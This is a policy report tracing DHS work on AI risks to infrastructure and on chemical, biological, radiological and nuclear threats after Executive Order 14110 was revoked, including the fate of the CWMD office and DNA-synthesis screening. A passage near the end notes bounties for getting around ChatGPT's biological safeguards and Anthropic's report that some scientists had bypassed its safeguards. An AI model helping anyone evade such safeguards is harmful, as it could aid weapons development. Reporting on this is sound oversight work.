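# What Happened to US Homeland Security Work on AI Risk After Executive Order 14110 Was Revoked

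## What did Executive Order 14110 ask the Department of Homeland Security to do?

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, giving US federal agencies instructions on artificial intelligence (AI). It covered many subjects, including housing and hiring, but some of its most detailed passages concerned disasters in which AI helps someone make a biological weapon or causes a power grid or water system to fail. The order assigned much of the work on these risks to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. By then, agencies had finished most of its one-time homeland security tasks but had barely begun the yearly ones.

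An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. It can tell a department to write a report, set up a committee or start work on a rule, within the powers Congress has already granted. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. The official text of Executive Order 14110, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes the usual limits. Agencies had to stay within existing law and available funds, and the order gave nobody a right to sue if they failed to act. It also did not bind independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which it only "encouraged" to take part.

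DHS is the Cabinet department responsible for border security, immigration, disaster response and the defense of civilian government networks. Congress created it in 2002, after the September 11 attacks. A 2018 law established one of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in its present form. CISA coordinates federal efforts to protect critical infrastructure, which US law defines as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy, dams, financial services, health care, communications, and food and agriculture.

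Each sector has at least one sector risk management agency, the federal body that deals with its companies and operators day to day. The Department of Energy has this role for energy, for example, and the Treasury for financial services. There are nine such agencies, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. DHS is one of the nine and leads or shares the lead in several sectors. CISA looks for risks that cut across all sectors.

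Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. Hendrix (2023) wrote in *White House Executive Order on AI Gives Sweeping Mandate to DHS* that DHS had perhaps the longest list of any department. Some of its tasks had little to do with catastrophic risk, such as easing immigration for AI experts and helping developers deal with theft of intellectual property. The risk work is mainly in section 4.3, on infrastructure, and section 4.4, on weapons. Within weeks of the order, CISA published an AI roadmap aligned with it. The roadmap included plans to make AI systems secure and to protect infrastructure from malicious uses of AI.

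The order asked DHS to assess the dangers of AI, advise the people exposed to them, and check one safeguard, the screening of DNA orders. It gave most of the technical testing of AI models to other departments. The Commerce Department had to collect safety test results from companies building the most powerful models. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The Energy Department had to build tools for checking whether a model could produce nuclear, chemical, biological or infrastructure threats.

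### Section 4.3: infrastructure

The infrastructure tasks formed a sequence that began with risk assessments. Within 90 days, and at least once a year after that, the sector risk management agencies and the regulators of each sector had to assess how AI might endanger it. They had to consider whether using AI made systems more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks, and how to reduce those vulnerabilities. CISA coordinated the work, and the results went to the secretary of homeland security. DHS mostly received these assessments, though it also had to write them for the sectors it led.

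Next, within 180 days, DHS had to produce safety and security guidelines for the companies and public bodies that own or run infrastructure. As a starting point, it had to turn the relevant parts of the AI Risk Management Framework into advice that operators could use. The framework is a voluntary guide that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published in January 2023.

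The third step was the only part of section 4.3 that could have turned DHS's advice into requirements for infrastructure operators; the rest produced information or advice. Within 240 days of the guidelines' completion, the president's national security adviser and the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, were to coordinate agencies in taking steps to make all or suitable parts of the guidelines mandatory. The DHS secretary had only a consulting role, and any mandate would have had to come from agencies with authority over each sector.

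The order also required DHS to establish the AI Safety and Security Board, a committee of experts from companies, universities and government, to advise the secretary and infrastructure operators. It set no deadline for creating the board and no end date for it.

Section 4.3 also required the Treasury to report within 150 days on AI-related cybersecurity risks at financial institutions. It also required DHS and the Defense Department to run pilot projects testing AI tools for finding and fixing flaws in government software, DHS on civilian systems and Defense on national security systems. A related provision in section 11 required DHS to develop a plan for encouraging other countries to adopt the infrastructure guidelines, and then to report to the president on reducing cross-border risks.

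### Section 4.4: weapons and DNA synthesis

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Section 4.4 responded to the concern that AI could supply some of the expertise needed for CBRN weapons. Elsewhere, the order describes the danger as a model "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" who want to design, make, acquire or use them. Section 4.4 particularly emphasized biological weapons.

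DHS had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN threats, and how AI might help counter them. It had to consult the Energy Department, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and, as appropriate, AI companies, academics and outside testers of AI models. Its report to the president had to identify the types of models that might pose CBRN risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use, including any requirements for safety tests. The department's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office (CWMD) wrote the report.

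The order also called for a second, independent opinion from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private body that advises the government. It gave the Defense Department, rather than DHS, 120 days to sign a contract for this study, but set no deadline for the study itself. The study was to examine how AI could increase biosecurity risks, how it could reduce them, and whether federal data on pathogens, genes and proteins could become dangerous if used to train AI. The National Academies concentrated on transmissible threats that could cause epidemics or pandemics.

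The last group of tasks concerned synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. Laboratories routinely order these from commercial suppliers, which make a molecule to match the sequence that the customer sends. A supplier can screen the order, by comparing the sequence with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. The order split the job of strengthening this safeguard among several agencies:

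- OSTP had to write a framework to encourage suppliers to screen.
- NIST had to begin working with industry on technical specifications.
- Agencies that fund life-sciences research had to require grant recipients to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.
- DHS had to find out whether the screening worked.

The order required DHS to develop a framework for "structured evaluation and stress testing", then report every year on the results and recommend improvements. DHS's deadline was in late October 2024, 180 days after OSTP released its own framework. That release was on April 29, 2024, according to *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health department's preparedness agency.

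### What agencies had delivered by January 20, 2025

The table lists these tasks with calendar dates, counted from the order's signing or from the event that triggered the deadline. It separates one-off from recurring work because a finished report still exists after the order is revoked, even if it slowly goes out of date, while a yearly duty stops unless another law or directive requires it.

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline | One-off or recurring | Delivered by January 20, 2025? |
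|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment for each infrastructure sector | Sector risk management agencies and regulators, with CISA; results to DHS | January 28, 2024, then at least yearly | Recurring | First round yes; second round due at the end of January 2025 |
| Safety and security guidelines for infrastructure operators | DHS | April 27, 2024 | One-off | Yes |
| Steps toward making the guidelines mandatory | National security adviser and OMB director, consulting DHS | About December 25, 2024 | One-off | Unconfirmed |
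| AI Safety and Security Board | DHS | None | Standing body | Yes |
| Pilot of AI tools for finding flaws in civilian government software, with a report | DHS | April 27, 2024 (pilot); July 26, 2024 (report) | One-off | Yes |
| Evaluation of AI and CBRN threats, with a report to the president | DHS | April 27, 2024 | One-off | Yes |
| Outside study of AI and biosecurity | Defense Department, through the National Academies | February 27, 2024, for the contract; none for the study | One-off | Contract yes; study probably not |
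| Framework for testing DNA-synthesis screening | DHS | About October 26, 2024 | One-off | Yes, in an initial version |
| Report on the results of that testing | DHS | Yearly, with no fixed first date | Recurring | Probably not; the framework was about three months old |
| Plan for promoting the guidelines abroad, then a report on cross-border risks | DHS, with the State Department | July 26, 2024 (plan); about 180 days later (report) | One-off | Plan yes; report due in late January 2025 |

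Much of the last column rests on the Biden White House's own progress reports, which always described the work as on schedule. In January, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that nine agencies had submitted assessments covering every sector. In April, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) included the guidelines, the 22-member board and the DHS report on chemical and biological threats, and declared every 120-day task complete. That would include the National Academies contract, though the announcement does not name it. In July, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) added the results of the software pilots.

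Outside checks were more cautious but did not contradict the general picture. Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, looked for public evidence on the 21 requirements across the whole order that were due in the first 90 days. It could verify 11 as fully implemented and another eight as in progress. Stanford HAI last updated its assessments in June 2024, so its tracker does not show whether agencies met the later deadlines. The evidence is better for the infrastructure work because GAO obtained and read the 17 assessments, which covered the 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO confirmed that the agencies had submitted them as required but found gaps in all 17.

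I would put less weight on the "yes" for DNA screening.

The order called for a way to run structured tests on suppliers' screening. By October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), DHS had "an initial framework with principles" for evaluating screening in the future. That phrase could describe a working test program or a short statement of intent.

The National Academies study was still in progress that month, when a committee member resigned. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, is dated the following year, 2025.

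The largest uncertainty is about the step toward mandatory guidelines. If the 240 days ran from the April 29 announcement, they ended on December 25, 2024, eight weeks after the White House's one-year progress report and less than four weeks before the change of president. Even if agencies had started promptly, they would have had almost no time to write a binding rule.

Two other deadlines fell just after the revocation. DHS told GAO it expected the second round of sector assessments by the end of January 2025. In October 2024, the White House promised DHS's international report within 90 days, which works out to January 28, eight days after Trump revoked the order.

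## What did revoking the order cancel, and what did it leave in force?

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, by including it in a list of 78 Biden orders and memoranda in Executive Order 14148. The text in the Federal Register (2025) justifies the list as a whole, mainly by objecting to diversity programs, immigration policy and climate policy. It mentions AI only in the line that lists Executive Order 14110.

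The revocation ended the instructions in Executive Order 14110 at once, but it did not require DHS to withdraw anything it had already written. Under Executive Order 14148, the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council had to review what agencies had done under all the orders it revoked and "take necessary steps to rescind, replace, or amend such actions as appropriate". The national security adviser had 45 days to separately review Biden's national security memoranda, including the 2024 memoranda on AI and on infrastructure security.

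The order also included a standard clause that preserved any authority the law grants to a department, so DHS kept every power Congress had given it. It could have continued its AI risk work by choice, unless the president told it to stop.

### The review of earlier actions

On January 23, Trump signed a second order, this one entirely about AI. Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", set up a review of everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. The president's science and technology assistant, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and the national security adviser had to start the review "immediately" and work with the heads of relevant agencies (Federal Register, 2025).

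According to the full text on CustomsMobile, a site that reprints US law, the reviewers had to compare each action with a one-sentence policy. That policy committed the United States to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance" to promote a competitive economy, national security and "human flourishing". If an action was or might be inconsistent with the policy, or an obstacle to it, the agency head had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. If that could not happen immediately, officials had to grant any exemptions that existing rules allowed in the meantime.

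This test is broad, but it applies to one action at a time, so a document stayed in place until somebody identified it as a problem. Because national security was one of the policy's three aims, an official could have defended a report on biological weapons or power grid failures as serving the policy.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, published the next day, considered three possible outcomes. The administration might keep the measures that supported US leadership and drop the burdensome ones, repeal everything and start again, or repeal everything without replacing it. The article describes the review as lasting 180 days, but the order sets 180 days as the deadline for a new AI Action Plan and gives the review no end date. The order's only other deadline gave OMB 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy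 AI.

The administration mainly objected to the burden on companies. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), the White House said Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and argued that the order's requirements would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership. The administration also wrote in Executive Order 14179 that AI systems should be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

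The complaint about burdens fits most of the homeland security tasks poorly, because they required agencies to write reports and advice and placed no duty on private companies. It better fits the Commerce Department's collection of safety test results from AI developers. In September 2024, according to the Biden White House, Commerce proposed a rule to make that reporting quarterly. The complaint could also apply to the plan to make DHS's infrastructure guidelines mandatory.

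Critics said the administration was putting useful work at risk. Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of OSTP under Biden, called the new order "backward looking" (O'Brien and Parvini, 2025, *Trump signs executive order to cull Biden AI policies*). She said agencies would have to review initiatives that were already helping people, with the implied aim of unwinding them. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, argued in MeriTalk's *Trump Ends Biden-Era AI Executive Order* that the work followed bipartisan interest in Congress and largely matched Trump's own first-term priorities.

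Her second point has some support. Trump's AI orders of 2019 and 2020 remained in force, and the 2020 order promoted "trustworthy" AI in government. But those orders dealt mainly with research, technical standards and the government's own use of AI, so they are weak evidence that he had ever endorsed the work on weapons and infrastructure.

Assessments also differed on how much the revocation mattered in practice. The Council on Foreign Relations judged that the repeal itself had little substantive impact because agencies had essentially completed their tasks. Eric Gastfriend, who led the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation, told O'Brien and Parvini that agencies had frozen work on Biden's AI policies as soon as Trump repealed the order. These accounts are compatible because a freeze can stop new reports without affecting finished ones.

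### Duties, documents and legal authority

An executive order can give an agency a duty, and the agency may produce a document to fulfill it. The agency's power to act comes from another source, usually a statute. Revoking the order removes the duty, but other decisions determine what happens to the document and the power.

Revoking Executive Order 14110 ended the duties that had not yet been performed. DHS still owed the president a report on cross-border risks to infrastructure, due on January 28, 2025. From January 20 it no longer had to finish or send the report, though officials could still have used a draft.

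The revocation ended recurring duties for all future years. The clearest example is the yearly assessment of AI risk in each infrastructure sector. Agencies had delivered the first round in January 2024, and those documents remained on file, but the order no longer required a round in 2025 or any later year. I think the "little substantive impact" judgment is weakest here, because agencies can't complete a yearly task in advance.

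A September 2025 GAO inventory is consistent with this. It identified 94 current AI requirements, drawn from 14 laws, executive orders and guidance documents. Executive Order 14110 was not among the 14, and GAO's summary listed no task for DHS by name. But GAO counted only requirements that applied across the government or had government-wide implications, so it may have left out duties specific to infrastructure agencies.

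**Published documents** remained in place until an agency withdrew or replaced them. DHS's April 2024 infrastructure guidelines had always been voluntary, so a water utility, for example, could keep following them after the revocation. But the revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the guidelines, and the review could still have led DHS to change or withdraw them.

The two OMB memoranda prompted by Executive Order 14110 stayed in force after the order was revoked, until OMB replaced them. Executive Order 14179 required OMB to revise them within 60 days, by March 24, 2025. GAO reports that OMB issued the replacements in April, so the old versions remained in force for at least ten weeks after the revocation.

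A duty in the revoked order survives if Congress or a separate presidential directive also imposes it. For example, Congress told NIST in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to develop and update an AI risk management framework, and GAO still listed that task as a current requirement in September 2025. But DHS's instruction to turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework into guidelines for infrastructure operators came from the revoked order and had no separate legal basis.

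A statute can also give the government a power without requiring anyone to use it. Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial production for national defense, to make AI companies report their safety tests. Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect those reports but left the act in force. Biden's order also created the AI Safety and Security Board under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the DHS secretary set up advisory committees. After the revocation, the secretary still had that power but was no longer under orders to maintain the board.

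A measure can also stay in force because a separate presidential directive established it. Executive Order 14110 had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious cyber activity. In a March 2025 letter, which appears in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), Trump told the House of Representatives that he had revoked the AI order but that the emergency "remains in effect".

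Some of Biden's other orders covering AI stayed in force, but a president could revoke those too. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), an alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, noted that two of Biden's January 2025 orders were still intact: one on AI data centers and one on cybersecurity, which included a section on AI. Trump revoked the data center order on July 23, 2025.

### The 240-day deadline

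The plan to make DHS's infrastructure guidelines mandatory is harder to classify, because its deadline passed shortly before the revocation. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set the deadline at 240 days from "the completion of the guidelines" but did not define completion. There are two plausible starting dates:

| Starting date | 240 days later | Days left before the revocation |
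|---|---|---|
| April 26, 2024, the release date in Stanford HAI's tracker | December 22, 2024 | 29 |
| April 29, 2024, the date of DHS's announcement | December 25, 2024 | 26 |

The later date has better support. In a news release dated April 29, the Department of Homeland Security (2024) said it was unveiling the guidelines that day and had announced the AI Safety and Security Board the week before. Stanford HAI may have given the guidelines the board's date by mistake, or DHS could have completed the text a few days before publishing it. Either way, the deadline fell in December 2024, while Biden was still president.

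No public evidence shows that officials had taken the required step by January 20. The Biden White House described the guidelines in its October 2024 progress report but did not mention any move to make them mandatory. This omission is weak evidence of inaction, since the deadline was still eight weeks away at the time. Stanford HAI left all its status entries for this task blank, but it had stopped updating them in June.

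The Wiley Rein alert, however, is weak evidence that the guidelines due in December were finished. It states that the Biden administration had reported meeting its goals by the end of 2024, except for a few 2025 deadlines. Taken literally, that would include the guidelines, but the alert is a general summary that does not mention them, and the October report was too early to confirm work due in December.

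The wording of the task also makes it difficult to prove that nothing happened. The order required only "steps" toward a mandate, through regulation or other means, so officials did not have to publish a rule within the 240 days. A few unpublished meetings and a work plan might have been enough. I suspect any work was at that preliminary stage, but I am inferring this from the short time available and the lack of a public announcement.

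After January 20, the national security adviser and the OMB director no longer had to coordinate agencies' work on the guidelines. The guidelines remained available as voluntary advice, and agencies that already had legal authority over a sector could still use it to impose similar requirements.

A finished rule would have been harder to undo. Federal agencies generally have to propose repealing a regulation and take public comments before they can remove it, even if a related executive order has been revoked. This helps explain why Executive Order 14179 allowed agency heads to "propose" rescinding an action as well as rescind it. Even so, in the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*, lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth were unsure how the revocation would affect final rules based partly on Biden's order, such as a health department rule on algorithm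 transparency.

### Is there a public list of what the review rescinded?

There is no known public list of the agency actions rescinded after the review. Executive Order 14179 required the reviewers to identify conflicting actions and required agencies to deal with them, but it did not require anyone to publish the results.

The closest thing is Executive Order 14236 of March 2025, the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It followed from the first order's instruction to find more Biden policies to cancel. But it lists presidential documents, whereas the AI review concerned guidelines, reports and rules that agencies had produced.

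The replacement of the two OMB memoranda is public, but Trump had named those memoranda in advance, so their replacement shows little about what else the reviewers found. GAO's inventory does not record what agencies withdrew, because it covers only requirements still in force. OMB and OSTP officials declined to meet with GAO about the inventory, although OSTP sent written comments.

Without a list of the review's decisions, checking whether a DHS document is still on a website cannot prove whether the reviewers approved or rescinded it. A withdrawal notice, a replacement, or a statement from the responsible agency would be stronger evidence.

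## What became of the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats?

DHS finished its report on AI and CBRN threats nine months before Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Other agencies have since taken on two large parts of this work, testing AI models and screening DNA orders, but there is no visible follow-up to much of what DHS proposed. In April 2026, Congress broke up the office that wrote the report.

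### The 2024 report to the president

CWMD completed the 24-page report in late April 2024, and DHS made it public that June, according to MeriTalk. DHS Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas wrote in it that the office had worked with the Energy Department, private AI laboratories, academics, outside evaluators of AI models, and experts in AI and in CBRN weapons.

Bloomberg Government's *AI's Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024) quotes the central warning, that wide access to advanced AI "may create novel risks to the homeland" by making hostile people better at planning and carrying out CBRN attacks. CWMD reasoned that public AI tools could help such people learn what they needed to know, though they would still need a laboratory, which remained a real obstacle. But CWMD worried that cloud labs, which run experiments for remote customers, could let someone develop parts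 of a weapon unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

CWMD attributed part of the risk to "known limitations" in US biological and chemical security rules and their enforcement. It argued that growing use of AI would make these gaps more dangerous, and it was concerned about accidents as well as attacks. If CWMD is right, better laboratory rules would reduce the risk even without changes to the AI models.

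CWMD also found that AI developers used different methods to test their own models and had limited access to CBRN expertise, according to a summary by the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The tests included internal evaluations and red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful results out of a model. CWMD concluded that companies, government and academics had to keep working together.

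The report also covered AI's potential benefits. According to Axios' *DHS* (2024), CWMD wanted AI tools that could help trace an attack to its source, monitor compliance with weapons treaties and spot the signs of an attack in advance. CWMD also acknowledged that some chemical and biological models failed often, produced false information or relied on doubtful data. It expected the models to become more accurate with further development, although Axios noted that some AI experts thought certain errors would be hard to remove. These observations describe models from early 2024, which are now several generations old.

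CWMD relied on consultation and expert judgment. It did not measure what researchers call uplift, the knowledge or skill a would-be attacker gains from using an AI model. Measuring uplift properly takes an experiment, usually one that compares people who have the model with people who have only other sources. The report therefore offers no baseline for checking, in 2026, whether the danger has grown since 2024 or by how much.

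CWMD's report was not binding and mostly proposed guidance and shared standards. Mayorkas said it aimed to set "longer-term objectives" and guide possible later policy. The promised follow-up depended on CWMD continuing to exist. According to Defense One, a DHS spokesperson said the office would look for ways to carry out the recommendations through existing federal coordination groups and would build AI into its regular threat and risk assessments.

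### What happened to the recommendations

No agency has published a record of which recommendations the government carried out. The table compares the main ones with later federal policy. "Taken up elsewhere" means that another agency or order now has a similar aim, though not necessarily because of the DHS report.

| Recommendation in the 2024 report | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
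| A standard framework for outside testing of AI models before release and hazard reporting afterwards | Federal agencies test some models under voluntary arrangements | Partly taken up elsewhere |
| Protection of model weights against theft and leaks | A June 2026 order tells agencies to work with companies on AI security | Partly taken up elsewhere |
| A stronger culture of responsibility in the life sciences | A July 2026 policy holds researchers, institutions and funders accountable for high-risk research | Taken up elsewhere, in a stricter form |
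| Protection or exclusion of sensitive biological and chemical data from public training data | Plans for controlled access to restricted federal data; no known guidance on exclusion | Mostly dropped |
| Careful, staged release of code and weights for biological and chemical models | The AI Action Plan encourages open models | Dropped |
| Stricter access to high-risk design tools | New biosecurity policies put few duties on the tools' developers | Not carried out |
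| More oversight of access to remote-controlled laboratories | No known federal rule written for them | No public sign of action |
| "Safe harbor" for people who report vulnerabilities | Some companies run their own reporting programs | Left to companies |
| Regular sharing of AI-related CBRN threat information with states and localities | No known dedicated channel | No public sign of action |
| Education programs for policymakers, scientists and the public | CWMD's general training moved to another part of DHS | No public sign of an AI program |
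| Agreement among regulators on how to manage AI in chemical and biological research | Oversight remains divided among laws, guidance and self-governance | Not achieved |

Model testing has the clearest successor. The AI Action Plan gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the lead in evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks. In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which developers can choose to submit new models to federal cybersecurity agencies for review, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). CWMD had wanted broader testing and reporting, with third parties testing models and developers reporting hazards after release.

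Executive Order 14409 is also the closest thing to a follow-up on model weights, the learned numerical values that make a trained model work and that a thief could copy. CWMD had suggested measures to protect them, such as cybersecurity and insider-threat training. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security. It focuses mainly on cyberattacks, so it only partly overlaps with CWMD's proposal.

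Federal policy on open models has moved in the opposite direction from CWMD's recommendations. CWMD called for "granular release practices" for the code and weights of biological and chemical models, and Axios read its report as an argument that open models would make it easier for bad actors to engineer dangerous agents. The AI Action Plan has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, which Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security describes in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Hopkins supported wider research access to computing and data but wanted tiers of access for sensitive material.

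The plan proposed secure computing environments for restricted federal data and asked a White House subcommittee to recommend quality standards for biological data used in training. In the same guide, Hopkins urged the government to go further by identifying datasets that could raise the risk of a pandemic and controlling access to them. This is close to what CWMD had recommended for training data a year earlier, and Hopkins's call for it suggests that the plan did not include it.

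CWMD proposed that developers of specialized tools, meaning software that designs biological molecules or works out routes for making chemicals, apply "heightened standards" before giving people access. Two 2026 policies described in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, fall well short of this. The July policy on high-risk life sciences research covers some experiments that begin with computer-based design, but it does not prohibit purely computational work, including building design software, unless an "entity of concern" such as a hostile country is involved. The November policy on DNA orders places duties on suppliers and customers, but not necessarily on developers of design tools.

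The July policy did reflect CWMD's more general wish for responsible conduct. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting high-risk research, according to Nextgov/FCW's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). This is firmer than the "culture of responsibility" CWMD had in mind, but the policy is mainly about dangerous laboratory work, and AI is secondary.

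Companies have taken on some of this work themselves. The Congressional Research Service notes that OpenAI offers up to $50,000 to people who find a general way around ChatGPT's biological safeguards. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some people had got around its biosecurity safeguards. It described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. CWMD wanted developers to report this kind of information after releasing a model. Anthropic published it by choice, and no federal biosecurity framework of the kind CWMD proposed sets out when other developers must report it.

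CWMD had named the AI Safety and Security Board as one possible channel for sharing threat information, but the board did not outlast the change of administration. Officials may still discuss AI and CBRN threats with states through ordinary or classified channels, so the lack of a public program is only moderate evidence that the sharing stopped.

DHS is not known to have published a later assessment of the same question, and it had no duty to do so. The Congressional Research Service briefing, updated in November 2026, does not cite one, though it is short and covers only biology. A Senate bill, S. 4363, would direct that the next biodefense threat assessment cover the risks of engineering biology, which could partly replace the DHS assessment.

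### The end of the CWMD office

Congress established DHS's CWMD office through the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Act of 2018, according to the office's House testimony, *Securing our Nation from WMDs* (2024). AI was a small part of its work. Most of its money went to things such as radiation detectors, training, biological detection and grants to cities. The office's fate therefore depended more on the DHS budget than on AI policy, and the revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not decide it.

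The first reports that CWMD would close came while the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, was active in federal agencies. A Talking Points Memo reporter wrote that DOGE and DHS were about to shut the office. Days later, in *A Bit of Hesitation*, he reported hearing that they might be reconsidering. He thought the plan had more to do with a quirk in the office's legislative history than with its performance. An opinion article in The Hill said that CWMD cost less than 1 percent of the DHS budget and argued that World Cup host cities would be left "scrambling" for expertise without it.

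The administration then openly proposed dissolving CWMD and spreading its programs across DHS in its budget request for fiscal year 2026. Congress agreed in the DHS appropriations act for that year, which became law on April 30, 2026, seven months into the fiscal year. The legislative news site Legis1, summarizing a Congressional Research Service study, called the dismantling the administration's one major win in the act and counted nine other significant proposals that Congress had blocked.

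The act distributed the money and functions among several parts of DHS. These figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis*. FEMA is the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

| CWMD function | New home within DHS | Fiscal 2026 funding |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risk and detection planning; National Biosurveillance Integration Center | Office of the Secretary and Executive Management | $57 million |
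| Mission, capability and operational support | FEMA | $79 million |
| Training and exercises; Securing the Cities; Biological Support Program | FEMA | $138 million |
| Research, technical forensics and development of detectors | Science and Technology Directorate | $54 million |
| Large radiation detection systems and their support | Customs and Border Protection | $40 million |
| Portable detectors | Customs and Border Protection, Coast Guard, Transportation Security Administration and Secret Service | About $6 million |

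The amounts total roughly $370 million, about 9 percent less than the $409 million CWMD received for fiscal 2025. More than half of the money went to FEMA. But the office had also put these subjects under one official, and a budget table can't show what happened to that role.

Patrick Coyle, who writes about chemical security, reported in *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (Coyle, 2026) that DHS had replaced the assistant secretary who ran CWMD with a civil service coordinator. He considered the change significant and predicted that work on these threats would lose influence in the department. He thought some of the moves made sense. Customs officers already work with the radiation detectors at ports, for example, and FEMA already runs much of the department's training. A former training manager at CWMD had reported that her whole group had moved to FEMA. Coyle also pointed out that the law establishing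 the office still provided for an assistant secretary, and he called on Congress to rewrite it.

The staff who moved to the Office of the Secretary are probably responsible for following up the 2024 report, if anyone in DHS still is. They took over the work on CBRN risk, in which CWMD had promised to include AI. The Congressional Research Service's list of the act's funding lines does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether that promise survived the move.

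Those staff may move again. For fiscal 2027, the administration proposed a new office inside CISA's Infrastructure Security Division to house CWMD's strategy, policy, risk and threat analysis work, along with the biosurveillance center and several operational programs. This would reunite much of what the 2026 act separated, but the same request would cut CISA's budget, according to the trade association AFCEA. The proposal was still a request when the Congressional Research Service analyzed it in June 2026.

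### The National Academies study

The National Academies published its study of AI and biosecurity in March 2025, two months after the revocation. An expert committee reviewed the published science and heard from specialists but ran no experiments. It focused more on AI tools trained on biological data, such as those that predict or design proteins, than on general chatbots.

The committee concluded that the tools of the time could help design relatively simple things, such as individual molecules, including toxins. They were much less useful for altering an existing pathogen in a predictable way, and none could design a new virus from scratch, largely because the data needed to train such a tool did not exist. Someone would still have to make and test any design in a laboratory, which the committee considered a serious bottleneck. It also saw considerable benefits, especially in disease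 surveillance and in developing vaccines and treatments.

These conclusions sound less alarming than the DHS report's, but the two documents mostly address different dangers. According to Hopkins, general language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm by guiding those who lack expertise, while some specialized biological models could also increase the worst possible harm by helping to create something new. CWMD was concerned with both risks, and with chemical and nuclear weapons, while the National Academies mainly studied the specialized models. Their reassuring finding about the design of new viruses does not establish how much a chatbot might help someone cause harm with a known virus.

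The finding about viruses also soon became outdated. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses posed no threat to people, and the researchers had started from a well-studied natural virus, so the work fell short of designing a human pathogen. But it shows why the committee advised the government to keep watching for new datasets and capabilities, and to prepare responses in advance. CWMD would have been one suitable office to do that monitoring.

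### DNA-synthesis screening

Screening of DNA orders came back more fully than any other part of this work, although it took almost two years. Companies had screened orders long before Executive Order 14110. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). Biden's order then tied federal life-sciences funding to OSTP's screening framework.

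The revocation in January 2025 did not immediately remove that framework. Parts of it were set to take effect on April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On May 5, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, "Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research". The order mainly concerned gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, but it also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. ASPR posted a notice that agencies would do so.

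The administration thus kept the idea of a funding condition while putting the existing version in doubt. In July 2025, before the 90 days were up, the AI Action Plan endorsed screening again. It warned that AI "could create new pathways for malicious actors to synthesize harmful pathogens", a line quoted in CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*. The plan made two recommendations on screening:

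- Institutions with federal research funding should have to use suppliers that screen sequences and verify customers, and the government should enforce this instead of accepting suppliers' own assurances.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about potentially fraudulent or malicious customers.

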